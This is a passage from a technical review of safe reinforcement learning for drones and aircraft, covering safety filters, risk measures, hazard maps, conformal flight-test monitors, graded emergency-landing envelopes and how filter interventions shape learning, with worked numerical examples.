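All these rates are multiples of 1/128, so each case probably had 128 test flights. If so, the 20-point gain from the cost limit among 300 obstacles is too large to be explained by chance in the test flights, although another training run might give a different result. The reward already included a penalty of 50 for a collision, so the gain probably came from the separate limit and the cost assigned to near misses.

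The success rate stayed around or above 94% for most maximum speeds between 2 and 11 m/s, but fell noticeably above 8 m/s among 300 obstacles. The cost limit cannot make up for a sensor range that is too short. At 8 m/s, the drone crosses its sensor range in half a second and would have to brake at 8 m/s² to stop within it.

### Why the drone can still crash during training

Like a penalty for crashing, the multiplier λ responds only to costs the drone has already incurred. If λ starts too low, the drone has to fly too close to obstacles or hit them before λ rises. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* that such methods may eventually find a safe policy but generally cannot rule out violations during training.

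A policy that meets the limit may still crash. Suppose a flight lasts 500 steps and the only cost is 1 for a crash in the last step. That crash adds 1/500 = 0.002 to the flight's average cost per step. A limit as low as 0.0001 would still allow one flight in twenty to end in a crash.

Zhang and colleagues do not report their cost limit or how many crashes occurred during training. Their test therefore shows that the final policy is safer, but not that the drone could learn safely in a real forest. Even the final policy failed on 5.5% of test flights among 300 obstacles.

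### Confidence-based filters

Curi and colleagues place a safety filter between the learned policy and a simulated system to keep the system safe while it learns. For the filter, a dynamics model counts as plausible if it stays within μ ± βσ for every state and action, the same kind of bound as with a Gaussian process.

The filter relies on a learned value V(x), the expected total discounted cost of following a backup policy from state x under the worst plausible model. Each unsafe state must have a cost of at least some fixed amount. The simplest choice is a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

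To learn V, the program sets up a contest in simulation. One policy chooses commands to keep the cost low, while an opponent chooses the model error at each step to make it high. The opponent can shift each prediction anywhere within the plausible range, which turns the search for the worst model into another reinforcement learning problem. In flight, the filter uses the resulting backup policy and its value V as follows:

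```
at every time step, in state x:
    if V(x) is above the threshold ξ:
        apply the backup policy
    otherwise:
        among the commands for which the expected V of the next state
        is at most ξ under the worst plausible model error,
        apply the one closest to the proposed command
```

With a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, every unsafe state has a value of at least 1, so the threshold ξ must be below 1. If the expected value of the next state is at most 0.05, the chance that this state is unsafe is at most 5%, because a higher chance would by itself raise the expected value above 0.05. A lower threshold makes the aircraft safer but the filter more conservative.

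The filter looks only one step ahead because V summarises the costs after that. It therefore has much less to compute in flight than the predictive safety filter, which has to find a sequence of actions.

The guarantee covers a finite number of steps K. It gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that every state during those steps is safe, if several conditions hold:

- The true dynamics must lie within the model's bounds for all states and actions at once, with a known probability.
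- From every safe state, the backup policy must reduce V on average under every plausible model, unless V is already at its minimum.
- The flight must start in a state where V is at most ξ.

The proof also assumes that the learning program finds the best backup policy and its true value. If the model is wrong with probability 5% and noise makes the backup policy fail with probability 2%, the combined bound on the failure probability is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.001 = 6.9%. A better backup policy cannot reduce this bound below the 5% that comes from model error.

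In one test, a simulated aeroplane started with a pitch angle of −0.2 radians (about −11°) and had to approach zero without exceeding it. Each method ran for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Only the filter had no violations, and it earned about as much reward as the other methods, including a Lagrangian one. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the filter and one other method avoided all violations. The robot could stay within its limit by doing nothing, but the aeroplane needed the learned backup policy.

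This is good evidence that a filter can protect a system during training when an average-cost limit does not. However, the first ten episodes used random commands to collect data for the model. Those commands happened to be safe from that starting state, but it would be dangerous to assume the same on a real aircraft. A test without violations also does not show that V satisfied the conditions of the proof.

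### Risk-sensitive inhibitory control

The worst plausible model may be very unlikely, and searching for it makes training harder. In *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues instead assume that the designer can assign a probability distribution to the possible models. Their filter suppresses the learned policy's action when that action is too risky. They call this method *inhibitory control*, after the psychological term for suppressing a habitual response.

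The method gives bad outcomes extra weight with a *risk operator*:

R_β[C] = (1/β) · log E[exp(βC)].

This β is a measure of caution and has nothing to do with the model bounds in the previous method. For the 100 flights in which five cost 10, the operator gives:

| β | R_β |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 9.4 |

The operator returns nearly the average cost when β is small and nearly the worst possible cost when β is very large. Unlike CVaR, it accounts for all outcomes, not only the worst fraction.

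The program first learns a backup policy that minimises the expected cost, together with its value V. The largest value that still guarantees a safe state is ξ̄. The filter uses a lower threshold ξ and chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

R_β[V(next state)] ≤ ξ.

If the backup policy satisfies this condition from every state with a value up to ξ̄, the chance that the next value exceeds ξ̄ is at most

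δ = exp(−β(ξ̄ − ξ)).

With ξ̄ = 1, ξ = 0.4 and β = 5, this gives a risk of e⁻³, or about 5%, for a single step. To guarantee a 95% chance of staying safe over the 300 steps of a flight in the room, δ must be no more than about 0.00017, which requires β to be about 14.5 with the same thresholds.

If β is too high, no command meets the condition, and Lederer and colleagues describe the controller as "too phobic to act". They suggest adjusting β and ξ during flight to come as close as possible to the desired probability.

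A guarantee can hold for unlimited time if the disturbance has a known bound. The filter then lowers its threshold by the most that the disturbance could add to V. The remaining uncertainty is about which model is correct. Because the correct model stays the same from step to step, the risk does not accumulate during the flight as it would with random noise.

However, the proof relies on a grid of points that covers the safe region, as in the barrier method of Wang and colleagues. By the paper's formula, a region one unit across in six state variables may need 216 million points for every state to be within 0.05 units of a grid point. The bound on the failure probability at one point is then multiplied by the number of points. Lederer and colleagues consider this version best suited to small disturbances and mildly nonlinear dynamics.

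In a simple simulation, a vehicle had to steer around a circular obstacle while its motion was uncertain in only one direction. The filter added a safety margin only in that direction and let the vehicle come very close to the obstacle in the other. A fixed margin all the way round would have been more conservative. Like any calculation with assumed probabilities, the method is limited by the distribution it assumes. If that distribution leaves out a damaged motor, even a very large β gives the damage no weight.

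### Hazard maps and reachable sets

These filters divide states into safe and unsafe, but a drone with a fault may have to fly somewhere that is only less dangerous than the alternatives. *PRREACH* (Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) combines reachable sets with *hazard maps*, which assign a probability of harm to each position. It uses population and building densities in Philadelphia to approximate the risk of hitting a person or a building.

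At each step k, PRReach computes a zonotope that contains all the states the drone could be in. It then averages the hazard map over this set to get a risk pₖ, and combines the steps:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

If the risk is 2% at each of 25 steps, the total is about 40%.

The drone follows a linear control law, which multiplies its state by a matrix of gains K to get the motor commands. PRReach looks for a new matrix K′ that keeps the total risk below a threshold and is as close as possible to the original, measured by

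‖K − K′‖ = √(sum of the squared changes to all gains).

PRReach changes the control law itself, whereas a filter changes one command at a time. The operator can compute a new law for each likely fault before the flight (*offline*) or compute one during the flight once a fault occurs (*online*).

Fronda and colleagues simulated a 1.5 kg quadrotor with a weak rotor, a sensor error or wind. They compared PRReach with a linear quadratic regulator under the same condition. The following averages come from 100 simulated flights for the risk of hitting a person:

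| Problem | Risk reduction offline | Risk reduction online | Change in final distance from target, offline | Change in final distance from target, online | Average time to compute online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rotor | 24% | 48% | +311% | +43% | 9 s |
| Sensor error | 8% | 44% | +38% | −28% | 8 s |
| Wind | 24% | 53% | −4% | −28% | 54 s |

The reductions in risk of up to 24% offline and 53% online are relative to a conventional controller that ignores the hazard map. For buildings, the reductions were only 3–4% offline and 24–29% online. The remaining risk can still be high. In an example with a weak rotor, the calculated risk fell from 0.79 to 0.61.

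The original control law was not learned, so these tests do not show that PRReach can make a learning controller safer. A neural network policy has no single gain matrix to adjust, and PRReach requires linear dynamics. A designer could use PRReach to prepare a recovery controller, but would still need a rule for when to switch to it.

The online result is also hard to use in flight. Computing the law that gave the 53% reduction took 54 seconds on average and almost 400 seconds in the slowest case. The simulated flights lasted only 0.25 seconds (25 steps of 0.01 seconds), so they would have ended long before the new law was ready. Fronda and colleagues acknowledge that online computation may not be feasible for wind and suggest using the precomputed law instead.

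The risk measure treats every state in the reachable set as equally likely, so more uncertainty can make a flight look less risky. Suppose the set covers 100 m², of which 10 m² is a crowded street with a hazard of 0.5 and the rest is empty. The average risk is 5%. If a less accurate model adds another 100 m² of empty ground to the set, the average falls to 2.5%, although the drone is no safer. The averaged tile scores in the 2016 operative metric have a similar weakness.

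### A calibrated alarm for flight tests

The probabilities in a hazard map or a learned model may be wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases to calibrate a score without assuming a particular distribution of errors. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses it to tell a test pilot when to abort a manoeuvre. The pilot sees a continuous measure of risk instead of an on-or-off sensor reading, and gets an alert when the risk crosses a chosen level.

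In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot commands full rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The aircraft becomes unsafe if its sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alert should come at least 0.25 seconds earlier. The aircraft's exact parameters are unknown, so the program simulates many aircraft with parameters drawn from a known range.

The monitor works in three stages. First, a linear model uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. Next, the monitor compares the prediction y with predictions from earlier simulated flights:

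s(y) = (distance to the nearest unsafe case)² − (distance to the nearest safe case)².

A low score means the prediction looks more like the unsafe cases. Calibration determines how low the score must be to trigger an alert.

To calibrate the monitor, the program computes the score of each of N unsafe cases as if that case were new, comparing it only with the others. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at rank

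k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

as the alert threshold, where ε is the accepted share of missed dangers. With 199 unsafe cases and ε = 5%, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the monitor alerts the pilot whenever the score is at or below the 190th.

If the next unsafe flight comes from the same distribution as the 199 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks when all the scores are sorted together. In at least 190 of these 200 positions, it falls at or below the 190th calibration score, so the monitor misses at most 5% of unsafe flights on average. With fewer than 19 unsafe calibration cases, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of cases, and no threshold from the data can guarantee a 5% miss rate.

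Feldman and colleagues calibrated the monitor on ten datasets, each with 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The share of missed dangers stayed below the chosen maximum, and the monitor rarely raised an alarm on safe flights. It performed better than most alternatives, including one that used only the current sideways acceleration, but a score based on the predicted acceleration and the known 0.5 g limit did better. The monitor's nearest-neighbour score is therefore most useful when the safety limit is too complicated to check in flight.

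The guarantee covers only missed alerts. It does not limit false alarms or ensure that the pilot can recover after an alert. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a simple signal.

### When the real aircraft differs from the simulation

The counting argument assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated ones. If its damping lies outside the simulated range, or its behaviour is nonlinear in a way the simulation leaves out, the 5% limit no longer applies, and the method provides no other limit on the miss rate. The test flights came from the same simulator as the calibration cases, so they could not reveal this problem.

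Even with a perfect simulator, the 5% is an average over many possible aircraft. A particular aircraft has fixed parameters, so if the monitor misses the danger on that aircraft once, it may miss it every time the same manoeuvre is repeated.

A learning controller also changes how the aircraft flies, so calibration cases from an earlier policy may not represent the states that the current policy reaches. The designer would have to recalibrate after each significant update, and doing so on a real aircraft would mean collecting new unsafe cases, which the monitor is supposed to avoid.

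### Grading emergency landings

Constraints can also limit how severely and for how long an aircraft leaves its normal operating range. In an emergency, the usual limits may be too strict. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into a nominal region, a degraded region that the aircraft may enter for a limited time, and a critical region that it must never enter.

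They apply this to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that has lost its engine at a height of up to 36 m. Its airspeed is nominal between 66 and 79 m/s, degraded outside that range down to 61 m/s or up to 84 m/s, and critical beyond those limits. The aircraft must touch down at a nominal airspeed, sinking at no more than 0.91 m/s.

Time in the degraded region uses up a *violation budget* Q:

∫ ℓ(x(t)) dt ≤ Q.

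The cost rate ℓ is zero in the nominal region and rises towards 1 outside it. A parameter λ, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier, sets how steeply the rate rises with distance from that region. If the aircraft spends four seconds at a cost rate of 0.25 and five seconds at 0.8, it uses 1 + 4 = 5 units.

The program treats the remaining budget as an extra state variable and computes the landing envelope with the Hamilton–Jacobi method. A state belongs to the envelope if the pilot or autopilot can land from it within the budget even under the worst allowed disturbance. Mballo and colleagues prove that raising λ can only shrink this envelope, and that the envelope changes continuously with λ.

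With a budget of 5, all the states at a height of 30 m from which the aircraft could land safely were in the degraded region. A rule that excluded this region would therefore have classified every state at that height as unsafe. This is a strong reason to use degrees of safety in an emergency, although the results come from simulations of an aircraft model with only three state variables.

The designer still has to choose how much degraded flight to tolerate. Mballo and colleagues required the envelope to include no more than 35% of the degraded region. Their search then found λ = 3.66, which allowed a guaranteed landing from up to 33.46 m. The 35% limit is a share of the state space, not a probability of damage. Lowering it would remove the guarantee that the aircraft can land within the budget after an engine failure at 33 m, without making that failure less dangerous.

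### Who sets the accepted risk

None of these methods can calculate how much risk is acceptable. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the designer chooses the cost limit and the weight given to near misses. In Feldman and colleagues' method, the user chooses the miss rate. Mballo and colleagues suggest that the aircraft's condition should influence the choice, with less tolerance for degraded flight in an aircraft with worn components than in one with most of its service life left.

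In PRReach, the operator sets the threshold, although the people under the flight path bear much of the risk. Fronda and colleagues note that drone operations often need a waiver that includes a measure of the risk, and they intend the method for regulators as well as operators. A regulator could set the threshold, or at least check the hazard map. Without that check, an operator could meet a strict threshold by using a map that understates the hazards.

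In their simulations, Fronda and colleagues set the threshold to the risk calculated for a normal flight under the original controller. This is practical because a regulator may already have accepted the normal flight. However, any error in that judgement carries over to the threshold, which may also be impossible to meet after a serious fault.

Whoever sets the limit also has to specify what it applies to. Suppose one test manoeuvre in 100 becomes unsafe. A monitor that misses 5% of unsafe manoeuvres then misses one in every 2,000 manoeuvres flown. If each flight is one manoeuvre, a 5% failure rate per flight is 100 times as high, and a 5% failure rate per time step would destroy almost every aircraft.

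The number of flights matters especially for a learning controller. If each training flight has a 0.1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 independent flights is about 63%. A limit that is reasonable for a single delivery may therefore be far too loose for training, where the designer needs to limit the total risk across all flights.

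## How safety interventions affect learning

When a filter replaces an unsafe action, it protects the aircraft but also changes the data the controller learns from. The controller proposes one action, but the reward results from the different action the aircraft carries out. Over many steps, this can slow learning, make the controller dependent on the filter, or lead it to keep proposing actions that the filter must replace.

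### Which action to record

*Q-learning*, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, stores a value Q(s, u) for every action u in every state s. The value estimates the discounted sum of future rewards if the controller takes u now and the best actions afterwards. After a step with reward r that ends in state s′, the program updates the value:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + η[ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, u) ].

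Here γ is the discount factor, η sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over all actions in s′.

Suppose the quadrotor is flying towards a wall. Pitching forward has a value of 8 and pitching back has a value of 3, so the controller proposes pitching forward. The filter pitches the quadrotor back instead. The reward for this step is 0, and the best action in the next state has a value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the update moves the recorded action's value halfway towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

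| Action recorded | New value of pitching forward | New value of pitching back |
|---|---|---|
| Applied (back) | 8 | 3.75 |
| Proposed (forward) | 6.25 | 3 |
| None | 8 | 3 |

If the program records the applied action, it learns something true about braking. But the value of pitching forward stays at 8, so the controller will keep proposing it and the filter will have to keep intervening.

If the program records the proposed action, the value of pitching forward falls toward 4.5 with repetition. However, this is the value of pitching forward while the filter prevents it. Once the controller has also tried pitching back often enough, both actions have a value of 4.5 because both make the quadrotor brake, so the controller has no reason to prefer the safe one. Raguse and colleagues note that filters can make different proposals hard to distinguish in this way, which may impair learning.

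Pollack uses the third option and leaves out all transitions that the filter controlled, as Hadjiloizou and colleagues did in the canyon flights. This keeps the data consistent, but the controller learns nothing from its unsafe proposals.

The learning method determines whether training can record the action the safety filter applied or only the one the policy proposed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that *on-policy* methods, which learn only from actions chosen by the current policy, have to record the proposed action. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from other controllers' actions, so they can record either action and treat the filter as an expert.

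A program that estimates the aircraft's dynamics must always use the action that was applied, not the one the controller proposed. If the record paired a proposed forward pitch with the slowdown caused by a safety override, the program would wrongly estimate that pitching forward slows the quadrotor.

A penalty on corrections can separate the two actions again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract

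α‖proposed action − applied action‖²

from the reward, where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty in the example is 1, the value of pitching forward approaches 3.5 and that of pitching back 4.5, so the controller learns to brake without the filter's help. Unlike a penalty for crashing, this one takes effect before anything has gone wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning based Algorithm with Safety Handling and Risk Perception* (Shyamsundar, Mannucci and van Kampen, 2016) combines Q-learning with SHERPA in a simulated navigation task. After 5,000 iterations, the learned values were within 10% of the optimal ones. SHERPA's interventions therefore need not prevent a controller from learning good values, although the result does not show how the controller would behave without SHERPA.

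### Depending on the filter

A filter that works well keeps the aircraft out of dangerous states, so the controller gets no data from them. A table of values would keep its initial estimates for those states. A neural network would extrapolate from safer states, where flying fast towards the goal may have earned high rewards. Near the edge of the safe region, the data may even make dangerous proposed actions look harmless, because the filter always corrected them.

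Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor. The quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, with limits on position, speed, angles and angular rates. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so the quadrotor could not follow the path exactly without breaking them. It earned up to one point for each of 250 steps, depending on its distance from the target.

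They used a predictive safety filter and PPO, which is an on-policy method, and made three changes to the training:

- The filter corrected unsafe actions during training, not only afterwards.
- The program penalised corrections in proportion to their squared size.
- Each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

The table compares controllers trained with all three changes to controllers trained with none. One of the controllers trained with none received a penalty of 0.1 for each step outside the limits. The last column measures how abruptly the commands changed when the filter was on. Abrupt changes are a sign of *chattering*, in which the controller keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing back.

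| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps outside limits | Abruptness of commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 16.4 |
| No changes, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| All changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
| All changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| All changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
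| All changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

With α = 1, the controller had the best score with the filter, but removing the filter cut its score from 214.1 to 31.2, which is what a drone would get by staying about a metre from its target throughout the flight. With α = 10, the average score was the same with and without the filter, although the unfiltered scores varied widely. Every controller broke the limits without the filter, so a good unfiltered score does not mean the filter is unnecessary.

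Controllers trained without the filter had the opposite problem. Their scores fell when the filter was added because they had learned to fly a drone that executed every command.

Safety during training improved greatly. The remaining 0.2% of steps outside the limits occurred because the filter used soft limits, which it could exceed slightly, with a penalty, when it could not find a plan within them. The improvement in the final score is much less certain because the best score was only 3.8 points above that of the controller with a penalty for violations, while scores varied by about 14 points between training runs and starting states.

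The changes also reduced the experience needed. With all three changes, the controller passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training without a penalty. The best setting needed 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest ordinary training with a penalty. Each step took about five times as long to compute, but this matters less on a real drone, where flight time is usually scarcer than computing time.

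Starting in safe states made learning much faster in the simulator. This speedup would be harder to reproduce on a real drone, which has to fly to each new starting state.

### From simulation to flight

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained controllers in a more detailed simulator and tested each one in five flights on a real Crazyflie. The drone had to fly a horizontal figure-eight twice in 15 seconds and could score up to 375 points. The filter was on in every real flight.

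| Training | Score in flight | Abruptness of commands in flight | Simulated training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No changes, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| All changes, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| All changes, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| All changes, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Compared with ordinary training without a penalty, the changes raised the score by up to 20% and made the commands up to 35% less abrupt, but at different settings of α. With α = 1, the score rose by 20%, but the commands were only 16% less abrupt. The controller trained with a simple penalty for violations scored almost as well and flew more smoothly than any of the controllers trained with the filter. In flight, the changes therefore improved mainly on a controller that had no incentive to respect the limits.

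The flights show that a controller trained with a filter can work on a real drone, but all the training took place in simulation, so they do not show that the drone could have learned safely in the air. The filter's error bound also left out some of the measured errors. The largest measured error was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. This made the filter less conservative but weakened its guarantee.

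### Safe curriculum learning

*Curriculum learning* starts with an easier version of a task and makes it harder in stages. *Safe curriculum learning* adds a safety filter. For example, a quadrotor might learn to control only its yaw while a conventional controller, the *supervisor*, handles everything else. In the next stage, it also learns to control its roll, building on what it learned about yaw.

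Transferring knowledge between stages is the hardest part, because the new stage may have more state variables and controls. Pollack copies neural network weights from parts of the old task to similar parts of the new one. For a row of masses joined by springs, the controller uses what it learned about one mass as its starting point for the next. This transfer is safe only if the copied policy keeps the larger system stable or a filter can correct it when it does not.

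The curriculum can also help SHERPA find a way back. In Pollack's combined method, the search predicts what would happen under the policy learned so far. That policy can correct errors along the way, which SHERPA's fixed random sequences cannot do.

Pollack also replaced SHERPA's intervals with predictions from ten randomly drawn models, because the intervals grew too fast. The smaller sets make backups easier to find but may miss the worst case. If a backup would fail under one in ten of the possible models, there is about a 35% chance that it fails under none of the ten drawn.

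Pollack and van Kampen (2020), in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Optimal Flight Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, applied the method first to the masses and then to attitude control of a quadrotor with uncertain dynamics. The task was *regulation*, which means returning the state to zero. De Buysscher and colleagues describe the results as successful. They extended the method to following a changing reference signal, and had the program estimate a model of the aircraft during training so that it no longer needed one in advance.

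At each step, the program adds a random excitation signal to the controller's proposed action, and SHERPA checks the result. The aircraft carries out the approved action, and the program uses the measured response to update the policy and the model. SHERPA uses the updated model for its next predictions.

With three masses, a controller that started on the full task without a filter soon failed. After two updates, its commands stayed at their limits. With the curriculum and SHERPA, the controller learned to follow the reference in the same total learning time. However, this comparison adds both the curriculum and SHERPA, so it can't separate their effects. The curriculum alone was safe until De Buysscher and colleagues added measurement noise to make SHERPA's benefit easier to see.

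### Learning to fly a quadrotor in stages

The simulated quadrotor gives a clearer comparison. Its roll and pitch had to stay within 30° of level, and its position had no limits. The controller learned in four stages:

| Stage | Learning controller | Supervisor | SHERPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yaw | Roll, pitch, altitude | Off |
| 2 | Yaw, roll | Pitch, altitude | Checks roll |
| 3 | Yaw, roll, pitch | Altitude | Checks roll and pitch |
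| 4 | All four | None | Off |

A fifth stage translated the learned commands into rotor speeds, without further learning.

In the example runs shown, the controller without a curriculum or safety filter did not find a stable policy within the 170 seconds of simulated flight available, and it repeatedly exceeded its roll and pitch limits. The curriculum alone let it learn the task, but it still exceeded those limits along the way. Adding the SHERPA filter kept it within the limits in stages 2 and 3.

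De Buysscher and colleagues also found that SHERPA made learning less efficient, because its interventions remove the excitation signal. Without this signal, policy updates are more likely to be unstable. The model is also less certain, which widens SHERPA's predicted sets. SHERPA then finds fewer new backups and has to follow old ones for longer, which removes even more excitation.

The Crazyflie's filter changes each command as little as possible and penalises the controller when a change is needed, whereas SHERPA can take over for many steps with a backup that contains no exploration. This difference may explain why the filter sped up learning while SHERPA slowed it. De Buysscher and colleagues suggest adding the exploratory excitation to the model's uncertainty, so that SHERPA could approve backups that include it. This would keep the data informative but widen the predicted sets, which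 could make backups harder to find.

The final controller followed its reference about as accurately as a conventional one calculated from an exact model. But the controller gains that De Buysscher and colleagues show after each stage come from training without SHERPA, so this result probably does not measure how much the filter hindered learning.

The method also depends on prior knowledge. De Buysscher and colleagues calculated the supervisor's gains with a standard design method that requires a model of the aircraft, and they acknowledge that designing the stages requires approximate knowledge of the dynamics. They chose excitation frequencies of 50 to 100 Hz or higher for the quadrotor without considering how fast its motors can respond.

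A more basic restriction is that SHERPA was tested only on linear systems with *decoupled* dynamics, in which each command affects only its own part of the motion. This is a fair approximation for a quadrotor close to level hover. At a 30° tilt, however, the same thrust provides 13% less lift than in level flight, so a roll command also makes the aircraft sink. SHERPA would then have to consider altitude when checking roll, and the controller's rewards would depend partly on the supervisor's actions.

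Computing time is another obstacle. One 40-second simulation with SHERPA took more than three hours on a 2013 laptop, about 270 times the length of the simulated flight. A current computer would be faster, but De Buysscher and colleagues conclude that the method cannot run in real time on conventional computers, let alone on board. They suggest OptiSHERPA as an alternative that needs less computation but would not provide SHERPA's guarantee.

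### Pseudo-control hedging

The Crazyflie's controller learns to account for its safety filter, but some learning controllers should not adapt to their filters' effects. Raguse and colleagues combine a conventional controller for a small fixed-wing aircraft with a learned part that corrects errors in the aircraft model. If the aircraft responds less than expected, the learned part increases its correction. During an intervention, however, the response may be weaker because the filter has reduced the command, not because the model is wrong.

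They solve this with *pseudo-control hedging*, a technique that engineers originally developed for control surfaces that have reached their limits. In simplified form, the difference e between the aircraft's actual and desired motion changes as

de/dt = −Ke + a + Δ − h.

Here K is the strength of the conventional controller, a the learned correction, Δ the model error and h the part of the command that the filter removed. A *reference model* calculates the difference m that should remain if there is no model error:

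dm/dt = −Km − h.

The learned part responds only to e − m. If one subtracts the second equation from the first, h cancels:

d(e − m)/dt = −K(e − m) + a + Δ.

Suppose the model is exact, K is 2 per second, and the filter removes 20° per second from a command to roll. The aircraft then settles 10° short of its target. Without h in the reference model, the learned part would add a correction to close this gap, the filter would remove more of the command, and the correction would keep growing. With h included, the reference model also settles 10° short, so the learned part has no error to correct.

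Raguse and colleagues trained the learned part in simulation for 130 million steps and tested it on a simulated flight with changes in course, altitude and speed. The filter intervened at about 35 and 65 seconds, when the guidance system commanded attitudes outside the limits. Without hedging, the learned model corrections grew until they reached their preset bounds. With hedging, the aircraft stayed within its attitude limits, and the learned part did not counteract the filter.

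This solves a specific problem neatly, but the evidence comes from one simulated scenario. The filter's limits were also set in advance, at 30° for roll and pitch and between 50° and 100° per second for the angular rates. They do not cover the angle of attack, so the filter does not directly prevent a stall, which can happen at a pitch angle well within 30°.

### Measuring both safety and learning

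The simplest way to prevent failures is to stop exploring. When the quadrotor flew in circles under the proximity metric, its controller learned almost nothing new, but those flights would count as successes if judged only by the number of failures.

Measuring the failure rate also takes many flights. If an aircraft completes 100 independent flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 flights without a failure. The result would apply only if the controller stayed the same throughout, and a learning controller changes between flights. The count should include failures during initial data collection, before the filter is ready.

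Interventions are more frequent than failures, so they provide information sooner. Both their number and their size matter, because a filter that often makes tiny changes affects learning less than one that takes over for a second at a time. Interventions may decline because the controller has learned the limits or because it now stays in a small, familiar area. To tell which, the designer also has to measure how much of the state space the aircraft has explored. The measurement should cover speeds and attitudes as well as positions, because a drone can visit every part of a room without ever learning to brake from full speed.

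Testing the controller without the filter shows how much it depends on the filter. This test should run in simulation, where a crash is harmless, and measure both the score and the number of violations. On the Crazyflie, raising α from 1 to 100 increased the unfiltered score from 31 to 202 but lowered the filtered score from 214 to 202. The lower setting is better if the filter is reliable and will always be on, but if the filter might fail in flight, giving up 12 points for a controller that can follow its path without it is probably worthwhile.

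A more accurate filter can reduce the conflict between safety and exploration, as the updated disturbance bound did in the canyon flights. But the share of actions a filter allows is a useful measure only alongside a count of how often the aircraft leaves its predicted set.
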